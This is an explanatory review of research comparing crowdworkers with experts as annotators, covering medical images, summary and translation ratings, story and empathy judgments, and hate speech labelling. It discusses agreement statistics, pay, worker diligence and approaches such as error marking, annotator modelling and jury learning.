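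The experts' choice of images probably made the test easier, because tests built from agreed cases leave out the kind of borderline photographs that Krause and colleagues' panel had to discuss at length. Mitry, Peto and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing as a Screening Tool to Detect Clinical Features*, similarly tested for glaucoma with 127 images whose status experts had agreed on. The early tests were also small. Brady, Villanti and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid Grading of Fundus Photographs for Diabetic Retinopathy Using Crowdsourcing*, began with only 19 photographs.

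### Does feedback teach people to see?

Duggan and colleagues found that users in the ultrasound contest improved as they went along. After seeing about 75 test clips, the average user matched the reference 80 to 81% of the time, while the specialists' scores stayed flat. But some of this improvement may come from weaker users leaving sooner, since in the skin contest people who answered more were also more accurate.

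McNeil et al. (2023) found no significant learning in a different task. In *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs*, users of the same app outlined skin damaged by a transplant complication in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient. One group got more feedback than the other, but outlines did not improve significantly as users saw more photographs and corrections. Selecting the five most reliable raters worked best. At least for this task, the contest was better at finding skilled raters than at training them.

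The studies also disagree about whether a crowd's agreement indicates accuracy. When at least 80% of the answers for an ultrasound clip agreed, the crowd matched the specialists 96% of the time, which suggests that experts could review only the disputed clips. But McNeil et al. found that agreement on a photograph did not predict how good the outline was.

### Why almost every study reports success

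Ørting and colleagues reviewed 57 studies published before July 2018. Almost all concluded that crowds can label medical images. Only one, on finding dividing cells in tissue samples, stated that crowds could not always do the task. Ørting and colleagues suggest that the results are so positive because researchers choose tasks they expect a crowd to manage and journals are less likely to publish failures.

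The crowd studies covered a selective set of tasks. Brain scans were the subject of 9% of them, compared with about 20% in two broader reviews of medical image analysis. None concerned breast imaging, although some covered breast tissue under the microscope.

"Success" also means different things in different studies. *The application of crowdsourcing approaches to cancer research* describes one of the 57, a study by Eickhoff in which a crowd could not outperform trained professionals at spotting cancer in 569 breast biopsy images. However, experts worked faster and more reliably on images that the crowd had already marked. If the study counts as a success, it is as evidence that crowds can assist experts, not that they can replace them.

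These comparisons with experts are often weak. About a quarter of the studies used one expert as the reference. Of the 21 that used several, only three considered how well the experts agreed. In about 40% of the studies, the experts and the crowd did different tasks, and a third did not report how many people labelled each image. Some also reported accuracy only after using expert labels to remove bad workers, which can't be done for images that no expert has seen.

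### Pooling doctors

Adding opinions helps more reliably when each one comes from a doctor. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent decisions on whether to call a woman back after a mammogram. They tested majority voting and a quorum rule, under which a woman is called back if a set number of radiologists favour it. Both methods caught more cancers than single radiologists did and raised fewer false alarms.

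Suppose three radiologists each catch 80% of cancers and wrongly recall 10% of healthy women, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote catches 89.6% of cancers and wrongly recalls 2.8% of healthy women. Recalling every woman that at least one radiologist flags catches 99.2% but wrongly recalls 27.1%. Real gains will be smaller, because radiologists make some of the same mistakes.

In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) found that pooling the readings of chiropractors and radiologists also made diagnosis from lower-back X-rays more accurate.

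Pooling diagnoses can also partly make up for a lack of specialist training. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) pooled clinicians' and medical students' diagnoses of written cases. Two physicians together did better than one, and accuracy rose with groups of up to nine. Groups of non-specialists beat individual specialists on cases from the specialists' own fields. These non-specialists had medical training, so the result is weak evidence of how lay crowds would perform.

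Pooling diagnoses is harder when doctors can name any disease, because someone first has to decide whether differently worded diagnoses mean the same thing. Barnett and colleagues had experts do this, which is slow and, as *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* notes, introduces new disagreements.

### Rare findings, missing history and fine distinctions

Accuracy can hide a crowd's failures on rare findings, as it did for the worker who marked every hospital note negative. In the skin contest, the practice images showed the seven types equally often, but most test images were moles or melanomas. Participants missed the rare types more often in the test than in practice. Doctors reading scans also tend to overlook findings they seldom see, so practice on a balanced set may not prepare anyone for a realistic one. Ørting and colleagues mention one project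 in which crowds were particularly useful for rare classes, but their advantage was over computer programs, which have few examples of those classes to learn from.

A photograph also omits the lesion's history. For some of the harmless lesions, the reference label came from two years of follow-up visits in which the lesion did not change. A dermatologist in a clinic can ask whether a mole has grown, but one judging a single photograph has no more information than the crowd, so image-only tests remove part of the expert's advantage. A crowd that matches dermatologists on photographs alone may be good enough to label them for a program that will receive only photographs, but the test does not show that the crowd could diagnose patients.

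Fine sub-types also cause trouble because specialists often can't separate them reliably either. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (2023), twenty experts labelled 31 detailed features in magnified images of skin lesions. They agreed so poorly that the researchers merged the features into six broad ones, such as dots, lines and vessels, before giving the images to a crowd. The merged task is fairer, but a good score on it doesn't show that a crowd would recognise the finer features, and a program trained on its labels will not learn them.

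## Rating the quality of summaries, translations and other text

Summaries and translations have no correct score, only the opinions of people who know the subject or the languages, whereas diseases and skin lesions have correct labels, even if they are hard to find. Developers collect these ratings mostly to learn which of several programs writes best, so they can tolerate errors in single scores as long as the averages rank the programs correctly. Crowds and experts sometimes rank the programs differently, and collecting more ratings doesn't always reduce the disagreement.

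### Eight summarising programs

Gillick and Liu tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could replace the experts who scored the 2009 summary contest. They estimated that an expert needs about 25 minutes to read or skim the ten articles on a topic and another five minutes to judge each summary. At that speed, one expert would need nearly 48 hours to judge the summaries from eight programs on all 44 topics.

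The workers had a quicker task. They read the topic, its description and two expert-written summaries, but not the articles. They then scored one program's summary from 1 to 10 for overall quality, linguistic quality and information content. Two workers scored each of the 352 summaries for 7 cents apiece, and the whole evaluation cost $55.

Gillick and Liu admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 96%, but still rejected nearly 30% of the work because workers had submitted it in under 25 seconds, usually with the same score in every box, most often a 10. They also warned that they would reject scores far from other people's, which encourages workers to guess what others will say. Even so, two workers' overall quality scores for the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average, more than the gap between the experts' scores for the best and worst programs.

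Raising the pay to 10 cents led to more rejected work. Gillick and Liu suggest that low pay attracts people who care less about money and are willing to spend more time. This conflicts with Fort and colleagues' argument that low pay drives careful workers away, but Gillick and Liu's evidence is thin because they don't give rejection rates for the two prices.

| Program | Experts, overall | Workers, overall | Workers, linguistic quality | Workers, content |
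|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 | 7.03 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| B | 4.84 | 6.78 | 6.97 | 6.78 |
| C | 4.50 | 6.51 | 6.85 | 6.49 |
| D | 4.20 | 6.15 | 6.59 | 6.50 |
| E | 3.91 | 6.19 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| F | 3.64 | 7.06 | 7.78 | 6.56 |
| G | 3.57 | 5.82 | 6.33 | 6.28 |
| H | 3.20 | 5.75 | 6.06 | 5.62 |

Program F is a baseline that copies the opening sentences of the most recent article, up to 100 words. The experts ranked it sixth of eight, and the workers ranked it first.

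Gillick and Liu conclude that non-experts can't recover the experts' ranking. That is true for all eight programs together, but nearly all of the disagreement comes from program F. Without F, the workers' average scores give the same order as the experts, except that D and E, whose averages are 0.04 apart, swap places. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.62 with F and 0.96 without it. When Gillick and Liu adjusted for which workers had scored which summaries, D also fell behind G, but A, B and C stayed on top and H stayed at the bottom.

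The workers' scores were also less useful for telling programs apart. Gillick and Liu calculated how much of the variation in overall scores the judge, the topic and the program each explained on its own. The judge explained 44% of the variation in workers' scores and 28% in experts' scores, while the program explained 5% and 13%. Workers' personal averages ranged from 1.0 to 9.5, compared with 3.0 to 6.1 for the experts. Harsh experts had little effect on comparisons between programs because the same expert scored every program on a topic, lowering all the scores equally. Workers chose their own tasks, so a generous worker could raise one program's average and not another's.

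The 44% figure overstates how much workers differed. They did just over five tasks each on average, so well over 100 took part. Fitting a separate average for each of 100 people would account for about 28% of the variation in 352 random scores, compared with 2% for eight experts. The comparison of 5% with 13% does not have this problem, because both cases had eight programs.

### Readability standing in for content

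The experts also gave F their highest score for linguistic quality. The opening sentences of a news article read well in their original order, while the other programs tended to pull sentences out of context. But each summary had to answer a request, such as one to describe the newsreader Peter Jennings's lung cancer and its effects, and the start of the latest article may not do that.

When Gillick and Liu asked workers about content alone, the workers ranked F fourth, so they did notice that it was not the most informative. The problem was partly how they combined content with linguistic quality. Weighting linguistic quality at 60% and content at 40% reproduces the workers' overall ranking of all eight programs, whereas equal weights would have put A first. The experts must have given content much more weight, since they scored F at 3.64 overall despite giving it 6.70 for its language.

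Workers can judge readability from the summary alone, but to judge content they must compare it with other texts. At 7 cents, most workers have a reason to skip the comparison. Because they therefore tend to make the same error, mistaking fluency for accuracy, collecting ten ratings per summary instead of two would not correct it and would make F's first place look more certain. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites similar findings that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text by its form more than its content, and that crowdworkers find it very hard to assess whether a summary is useful or repeats itself.

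Selecting better workers may not help either, since Zhang and colleagues' carefully chosen workers agreed with each other about summaries but not with experts. A requester could instead ask about each quality separately and decide how much each one counts. Gillick and Liu suggest testing whether people can answer questions about articles after reading only the summaries. They also recommend having workers score some summaries that experts have already scored, which would have revealed the problem with F for a few dollars.

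### Translation in 2008

The organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation contest, collect human ratings of each program's output. *Fast, Cheap, and Creative* (Callison-Burch, 2009) repeated part of the 2008 evaluation on Mechanical Turk. Each screen showed a German news sentence, a professional English translation and the output of five of the eleven competing programs. Workers ranked the five from best to worst, with ties allowed. Five workers completed each of 200 screens, at a total cost of $9.75.

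Callison-Burch measured how often two people agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another. By chance, they would agree a third of the time. Experts agreed with each other on 58% of pairs. A single crowdworker agreed with the experts on 41%, and the combined ranking of five workers agreed with them on 53%. Giving more weight to workers who had agreed with experts on their first ten judgments raised the figure for five workers to 58%. Weighting workers by how often they agreed with other workers did equally well and needed no expert labels.

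Much of the benefit probably came from giving less weight to a few workers' ratings. The worker who completed the most tasks agreed with the experts about as often as expected by chance, which Callison-Burch took as a sign that the worker was clicking at random.

The workers' scores also ranked the eleven programs about as well as the experts' scores did. But 58% agreement is a low standard, equal to a kappa of about 0.37. The experts were also researchers from the contest who build translation programs, so the result shows that a crowd can match those researchers but does not show whether it would agree with professional translators.

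### Marking errors instead of giving a score

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators rate translations of texts from the 2020 WMT machine translation contest, from English to German and from Chinese to English. Each text had ten translations, including three by humans for German and two for English.

In one version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), translators highlight the errors in each passage, up to five, instead of giving it an overall rating. They read the passage within its whole document and give each error a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. A passage too garbled to analyse gets 25 points, and lower scores are better. A missing comma is usually minor, but it is major if it turns "Let's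 eat, grandma" into "Let's eat grandma". A passage with one mistranslated word that changes the meaning and one clumsy phrase would score 6. Three translators mark each passage, and their scores are averaged.

The translators ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both languages. In the contest's own Chinese–English ratings, crowdworkers ranked the only human translation they rated last of nine. The translators gave that same translation 3.62 points per passage, where lower is better, against 5.03 for the best machine translation.

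Freitag and colleagues also had crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals rate the same passages from 0 to 6. The table shows the rank correlation between each set of ratings and the error marking, calculated from the published averages.

| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| The contest's own, from 0 to 100 | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Crowdworkers, from 0 to 6 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
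| Professional translators, from 0 to 6 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The crowdworkers' results are mixed. For German, they ranked the translations in nearly the same order as the translators did and also put two human translations on top. The contest did worse for German, although its raters there were researchers and translators, not crowdworkers. For Chinese, the contest's crowdworkers compared each translation with another human translation instead of the original, so they may have marked down correct translations with different wording.

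The two groups of professionals match partly because Freitag and colleagues tried several sets of penalties and chose one that gave stable rankings and also matched the professionals' 0-to-6 ratings. That choice can't explain why the human translations came first, since they also came first when the researchers counted only major errors.

Error marking cost three times as much as simple ratings, but it made individual judgments more consistent. Agreement between two translators was 0.584 with error marking and 0.304 with simple ratings for German, and 0.412 and 0.169 for English. Simple ratings cost about the same from professionals as from the crowd, so the contest could have paid the crowd's price for professional ratings that ranked whole programs in nearly the same order as error marking.

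### Why better programs are harder to rate

Poor translations contain errors that any reader can see. Freitag and colleagues argue that as translation programs improve, noise and bias in the ratings obscure the remaining differences between them. Because of the noise, halving the gap between two programs quadruples the number of independent ratings needed to detect it with the same confidence.

Bias is harder to overcome, because the most visible errors disappear first as machine translation improves. In the Chinese–English texts, machine translations had only about 10% more penalty points for fluency than human ones, but about 50% more for accuracy. The English alone gives readers almost no evidence for telling the two apart, and adding more readers doesn't change that. From English to German, machine translations still had about twice as many penalty points as human ones for fluency and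 three times as many for accuracy, so a fluent German reader could tell them apart without checking the English. This may be why the crowd did better on German, although it also gave three ratings per passage there and only one for Chinese.

*Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment*, by Clough, Sanderson and colleagues, found a similar limit when comparing two search engines for the UK National Archives. Mechanical Turk workers and one expert from the archives judged how relevant each engine's top ten results were for 48 common searches.

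| Share of top ten results judged relevant | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Workers | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The workers and the expert both preferred engine A, so the archives would have made the same choice either way. But the gap between the engines was less than half as large in the workers' ratings as in the expert's, because the workers overrated engine B. Asked how satisfied they would be with the results, the workers gave A 4.18 out of 5 and B 4.08, while the expert gave A 3.90 and B 2.60.

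The workers' scores for individual searches also correlated less well with the expert's on the better engine, A (0.29), than on B (0.60). For searches on A where people wanted information on a subject rather than a particular page, the correlation was about zero. Clough and colleagues doubt that workers could compare A with a still better engine. Some of the difference may be statistical, because scores vary less when an engine does well on most searches, and this tends to lower the correlation. There was also only one expert, so we don't know how well a second would have matched the first.

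The workers cost $43 for 45 hours, less than a dollar an hour, and the expert cost $106 for about three hours. Using the workers to save $63 was reasonable for choosing between a good engine and a mediocre one.

### What the translation contests changed

In 2021, the contest's organisers tested automatic scoring programs against expert ratings, according to a report cited in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026). Researchers later introduced a cheaper form of error marking, Error Span Annotation. Annotators highlight errors and mark each as major or minor, without choosing an error category, then give the passage a score from 0 to 100. The 2025 contest used this method for 14 language pairs, as *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) calls Error Span Annotation and MQM the de facto gold standards in the contest's evaluations.

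Some projects have added a second check of each passage. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators reviewed errors that they, a colleague or an automatic program had already marked. The organisers have also looked at how difficult the texts are, and subtitled their 2025 report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", according to the references in *Pearmut* (2026).

Better methods do not make up for hurried annotators. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) had two groups re-rate English–Russian translations from the 2024 contest, seven by machines and one by a human. The first group were native Russian speakers with good English, who used the contest's own method with added examples of errors. The second were 13 professional translators, chosen through tests and interviews, who used a more detailed error scale.

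| Annotators | Median minutes per passage | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 contest | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Russian speakers, contest's method | 2.46 | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, detailed scale | 6.31 | 4.66 |

Most of the increase in reported errors came without changing the method, and Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the method. Time spent may matter as much, because both new groups worked far more slowly. Nobody checked whether the extra errors were real, but the new ratings separated the translations better. The contest's 0-to-100 scores divided the eight translations into two distinguishable groups, while the Russian speakers' ratings divided them into six and the translators' into seven.

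Going by penalty points, the contest's annotators had put the human translation first, but the professionals' careful ratings put two machine translations ahead of it. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machines may now be more accurate than human translators but less fluent. This nearly reverses the Chinese–English results from 2020, when machines almost matched humans on fluency and trailed on accuracy. If the change is real, raters who go by fluency would once have favoured the machines too much and would now favour the humans. The new result covers only one language pair and one human translation, so the change may not be general.

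Annotators may soon do less of this work. *Beyond Prompts* reports that its own AI evaluator marks errors about as well as experts at roughly a twentieth of the cost.

### Teachers and crowdworkers reading stories

Stories are harder to rate than translations because there is no original to check them against. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate story openings of up to 150 words. Reddit users wrote some of the openings, and GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the rest. Raters scored grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability from 1 to 5.

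Workers who saw only human stories or only machine stories gave the two kinds similar average ratings, even though the researchers had accepted only experienced workers from English-speaking countries. The teachers clearly preferred the human stories. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) repeated the test with three other teachers and found the same preference, though it was weak for grammar.

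Workers did rate the human stories higher when they saw a human and a machine story for the same prompt together. They could apparently see the difference but had no fixed idea of what a 4 meant. Jurgens's workers also did better at comparing word senses than at rating them on a scale. But comparisons can be inconsistent. Gillick and Liu abandoned a side-by-side design after a worker preferred summary y to x and z to y, but then x to z.

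Repeating a task on another day could also change the scores. Karpinska and colleagues ran the same task on three weekdays, with the same 200 human-written stories and entry rules but new workers each time. On the second day, agreement between workers was close to zero for all four qualities. On the third, the average relevance score fell from 3.71 to 3.46. A researcher who compared a new model's scores with scores for human-written stories from another day could mistake such a change for progress.

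Many workers barely read the stories. Workers can accept several tasks at once, and Amazon's clock runs on all of them, so its records can overstate the time spent on each. Amazon recorded one worker averaging 360 seconds per story, but the median gap between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. The fastest teacher took about four times as long. Dropping every worker with a median under 40 seconds removed about 42% of the ratings on average. Stricter entry rules, requiring a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, made little difference.

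The teachers also had trouble with the machine-written stories, spending longer on them and agreeing less about them than about the human-written ones. The machine-written stories came from GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models, so the study can't show that teachers would still see a difference between machine and human writing.

### Empathic replies

The most detailed recent comparison of crowdworkers and experts looks at how well a reply comforts someone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, rated the conversations on 21 components, such as whether the reply validated the person's feelings. The components came from three existing schemes and a fourth that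 the paper introduced. Crowdworkers had rated the same conversations with the same questions.

The median weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.58 between pairs of experts. It was 0.33 between the crowd's average rating and the experts' median rating. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but the median of the values it lists for the 21 components is 0.33.) An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.60 with the experts.

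Crowdworkers gave higher scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. Kumar and colleagues suggest that untrained raters reward good intentions, while experts look at what the reply does. In one conversation, the supporter said "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others took it as validating the person's feelings, encouraging them to say more or showing understanding. Three of the 21 components describe faults, such as dismissing someone's emotions, so a high score on those is a criticism. The crowdworkers' higher scores may therefore reflect a habit of choosing high numbers as well as generosity.

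Neither training crowdworkers nor averaging their ratings closed the gap with experts. In one of the four datasets, workers had up to an hour of training but still fell short of the experts' agreement on a question as simple as whether the reply tried to explore the person's feelings. In another, a median of three crowdworkers rated each conversation, and their average rating agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. One of the experts had trained with another, so some of the agreement between them may reflect a shared school of thought.

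For one dataset, the people seeking support had also rated the replies they received. On six components, such as feeling understood or cared for, the crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' ratings did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). Crowdworkers may therefore be better at predicting how a reply will feel to the person who gets it. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowdworkers and support seekers may both have scored generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar even if the crowd had no better sense of how the replies felt.

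## Hate speech and other judgments without one right answer

In Kumar and colleagues' study of supportive replies, the people who had received a reply knew best whether it had comforted them. Hate speech also raises the question of who counts as an expert. Depending on the project, the "expert" may be someone trained in a platform's rules, an activist who has fought racism for years, or a member of the group the post is about. These people can disagree without any of them making a mistake.

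### Activists, experts and the crowd

Zeerak Talat's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), which many papers cite under the surname Waseem, compared tweet labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowdworkers. The two groups disagreed systematically, according to *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021). *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that the crowdworkers labelled more of the text as hate speech than the activists did, even though both groups were trained. Perhaps crowdworkers react to crude words, while activists pay more attention to what a post says about a group.

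Outsiders may see more or less harm in a post than the people it is about, depending on the group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of the targeted groups with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people.

Experts also disagree with each other. For *BiaSWE* (2025), a Swedish dataset on misogyny, two to four experts read each of 450 posts. Every expert who read a post called it hate speech in 172 cases, and at least one did in 288. The share of hate speech in the dataset is therefore 38% if all of a post's readers must agree on the label, and 64% if one is enough.

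Experts still tend to agree with each other more than crowdworkers do. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), Cohen's kappa on single comments was 0.58 between experts and 0.36 between crowdworkers. Some of the crowd's extra disagreement is probably random error. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had an expert relabel 120 items from a crowd-labelled set of German TikTok comments. The expert's kappa with individual workers averaged 0.65, while the workers' kappa with each other averaged 0.47, as would be expected if the workers shared the expert's standard but applied it less carefully. The crowd's majority label matched the expert's on 88.3% of the items, so it was a fairly good substitute for this expert's label.

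### Beliefs behind the ratings

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five contained swearwords, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The workers also answered questions about their politics and beliefs. The table shows how these answers correlated with ratings of how racist the posts were. A dash means the correlation was not significant.

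| Annotator's belief or politics | Anti-Black posts | African American English posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | – |

The correlations for anti-Black posts are large, but part of the strongest one comes from overlap between the scale and the posts. The scale for racist beliefs measures resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts began "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal". People who hold that view are unlikely to call the post racist, so their low ratings are not careless mistakes, and asking them to read more carefully would not change them.

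For posts in African American English, racist beliefs explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. In a second study with 571 posts, some of them vulgar, conservative annotators rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

Neither study found that the annotator's race affected ratings of African American English. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite this work and an earlier paper as showing that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. Sap and colleagues, however, report that they expected this effect and did not find it. Only about 80 of the 641 workers in the larger study were Black, so it could have missed a small difference.

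Hate speech datasets rarely record annotators' beliefs, even though those beliefs can predict ratings well. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of these datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half of the total, report nothing about who the annotators were. Only three report annotators' political leanings.

### Asking for an opinion or imposing a rule

If people disagree because they understand "hate speech" differently, a definition might help. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 20 German tweets about refugees. Of 56 internet users, 25 saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet and 31 saw no definition. All participants judged whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was.

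Ross and colleagues asked two groups to rate tweets and showed one group Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. The definition did not consistently improve agreement, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.18 and 0.29 for all three questions in both groups. Participants who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who did not. Ross and colleagues conclude that participants partly adjusted their opinions to the definition. But the definition listed what Twitter bans, so participants may simply have used it to decide both whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned.

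The definition also seems to have had little effect on which tweets people found hateful. The share of participants who called a tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the two groups. If the definition had made no difference, the formula for the reliability of averaged ratings would predict a correlation of roughly 0.86 to 0.92 for groups of this size. Although individuals disagreed widely, the average opinion of about 30 people was quite stable.

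Ross and colleagues had also labelled 541 tweets themselves, and their agreement was low (alpha 0.38) even though they knew the definitions in the research literature. They concluded that annotators need clearer criteria.

Röttger and colleagues tested more detailed criteria by giving the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 Mechanical Turk workers. The first group answered whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. The second received a one-sentence definition describing hate speech as abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members. The third answered the same question as the second, with a full set of guidelines.

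| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

As in Ross and colleagues' study, the short definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions, but the full guidelines made untrained workers agree closely. Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so opinions would probably differ less on ordinary posts. The high kappa shows that workers read the guidelines in the same way, though not necessarily as their writers intended.

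Röttger and colleagues call instructions that ask for the annotator's own view "descriptive" and instructions that impose a rule "prescriptive". The choice determines what a split vote means. Suppose 6 of 20 annotators call a post hateful. If the project asked for opinions, 30% of these people find the post hateful, and a majority vote would discard that finding. A few answers may be careless, and asking the same people again some weeks later would help to detect them. If the project asked them to apply a rule, either some of them applied it wrongly or the rule doesn't cover the post, and the project should retrain the annotators or rewrite the rule.

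Many datasets fall between asking annotators for their own judgments and having them apply set rules. Röttger and colleagues describe one with eleven criteria for hate speech, including whether a tweet uses a "problematic" hashtag, which leaves the annotator to decide what is problematic. When annotators of such a dataset disagree, it is unclear whether someone made a mistake or they hold different opinions.

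*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses HateXplain, a dataset in which crowdworkers labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The paper attributes 42.6% of the disagreement to the line between hateful and offensive, and argues that annotators draw that line according to their values. That is more than the third expected if disagreement were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels, but most of the disagreement involves the other two pairs. Unclear instructions could also produce this pattern, since workers who don't know where "offensive" ends will disagree most about that line.

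### Whose judgment should count

The case for trained annotators who apply a written definition is strongest when someone has to make thousands of consistent decisions, as social media companies do. Users who think a written rule is wrong can also point to the sentence they object to, which they can't do with a crowd's unstated preferences.

However, a rule only moves the disagreement to an earlier stage, because someone has to decide what counts as hateful before the annotators start. If that person ignores the people most affected, the annotators will agree on labels that ignore them too. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They add that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that in earlier work, targeted instructions reduced racial bias in labels but did not remove it.

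Defenders of written rules can answer that affected people can help write them, and that a choice is easier to correct when people can see it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline an annotator relied on for each label. A critic could then tell whether a bad label came from a bad rule or from an annotator who misapplied a good one.

Others would give the decision to members of the targeted group, who may recognise things that outsiders miss. Davani and colleagues cite interviews about gang-related tweets, in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) studies emotions in tweets with varying amounts of African American English and takes its reference labels only from members of the community. Community members saw more emotion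 than outsiders did, except for disgust, which outsiders saw more often in tweets with many features of the dialect. On a general crowd platform, outsiders would usually outvote members of a small community.

But a group's members don't all think alike. *IYKYK* predicted that people within a community would agree poorly about text containing slurs that some of them have reclaimed. Anyone who treats the group as the authority must still choose which members to ask, and could pick those who share their own views. Sap and colleagues' results also suggest that a person's beliefs predict their ratings much better than their race does.

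A group can be divided over a post and still understand it better than people who have never heard the phrase it uses, so this objection doesn't show that outsiders judge as well as members. Experience may be a better qualification than membership, and projects could ask about it directly. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), annotators rate from 1 to 5 how relevant their identity or experience felt to each post and explain their label in at least 50 words. A project could give more weight to labels with high relevance ratings and convincing explanations, although someone would have to judge the explanations.

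A different response is to keep every annotator's label, as Dumitrache and colleagues did for medical relations, and also to model each annotator. Davani and colleagues point out that majority labels can be inconsistent, because two posts with the same phrase may get opposite labels only because different people read them. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 annotators, with at least three on each post. Their model has shared layers that process the text and a separate final layer for each annotator, so it predicts 18 labels for every post.

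The majority of these predictions matched the real majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a program trained directly on majority labels. On six emotions in another dataset, neither method was clearly better. The predictions were more useful for flagging difficult posts. They tended to split on posts that had divided the human annotators, and the program that made them was mostly wrong on posts where they split. A platform could send such posts to a human moderator.

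Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose whose predicted labels count. They used 107,620 social media comments that five people each had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The method has three steps:

1. Train a program to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the text, the annotator's past ratings and details such as race, gender and politics.
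2. Have the developer fill the seats of a jury, for example with six women and six men.
3. Draw 100 juries at random that fit this description, average the predicted ratings within each jury and take the median of the 100 averages.

The program's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard program that gave one prediction for everybody. The gain was largest for Black annotators, whose error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given the annotators' demographic groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, which fits the objection that group members don't all think alike.

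Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's annotators, and on average they reversed 13.6% of the standard program's decisions. Some of these reversals may have come from using a different program rather than a different jury. They can't be scored as better or worse because there is no agreed answer to compare them with.

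The main weakness of keeping every label is that it doesn't settle whether a post stays up or comes down. That decision waits until someone picks the jury, and Gordon and colleagues concede that this person could pick racist jurors or that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame. They reply that a majority vote also relies on a jury, which nobody chose and which was 74% white in their dataset. They want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can challenge it.

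### One post under each approach

Ross and colleagues give "the refugees will live off our money" as an example of a generalisation that may or may not amount to hate speech.

An annotator applying Twitter's 2016 rule would look for a threat, a call for violence or a direct attack based on a listed characteristic. The list included race, national origin and religion but not refugee status, and a complaint about money is hardly a direct attack, so a trained annotator would probably leave the post up. If the rule writers disagreed, they could add a sentence on posts that call a group a burden, and annotators would then treat all such posts alike.

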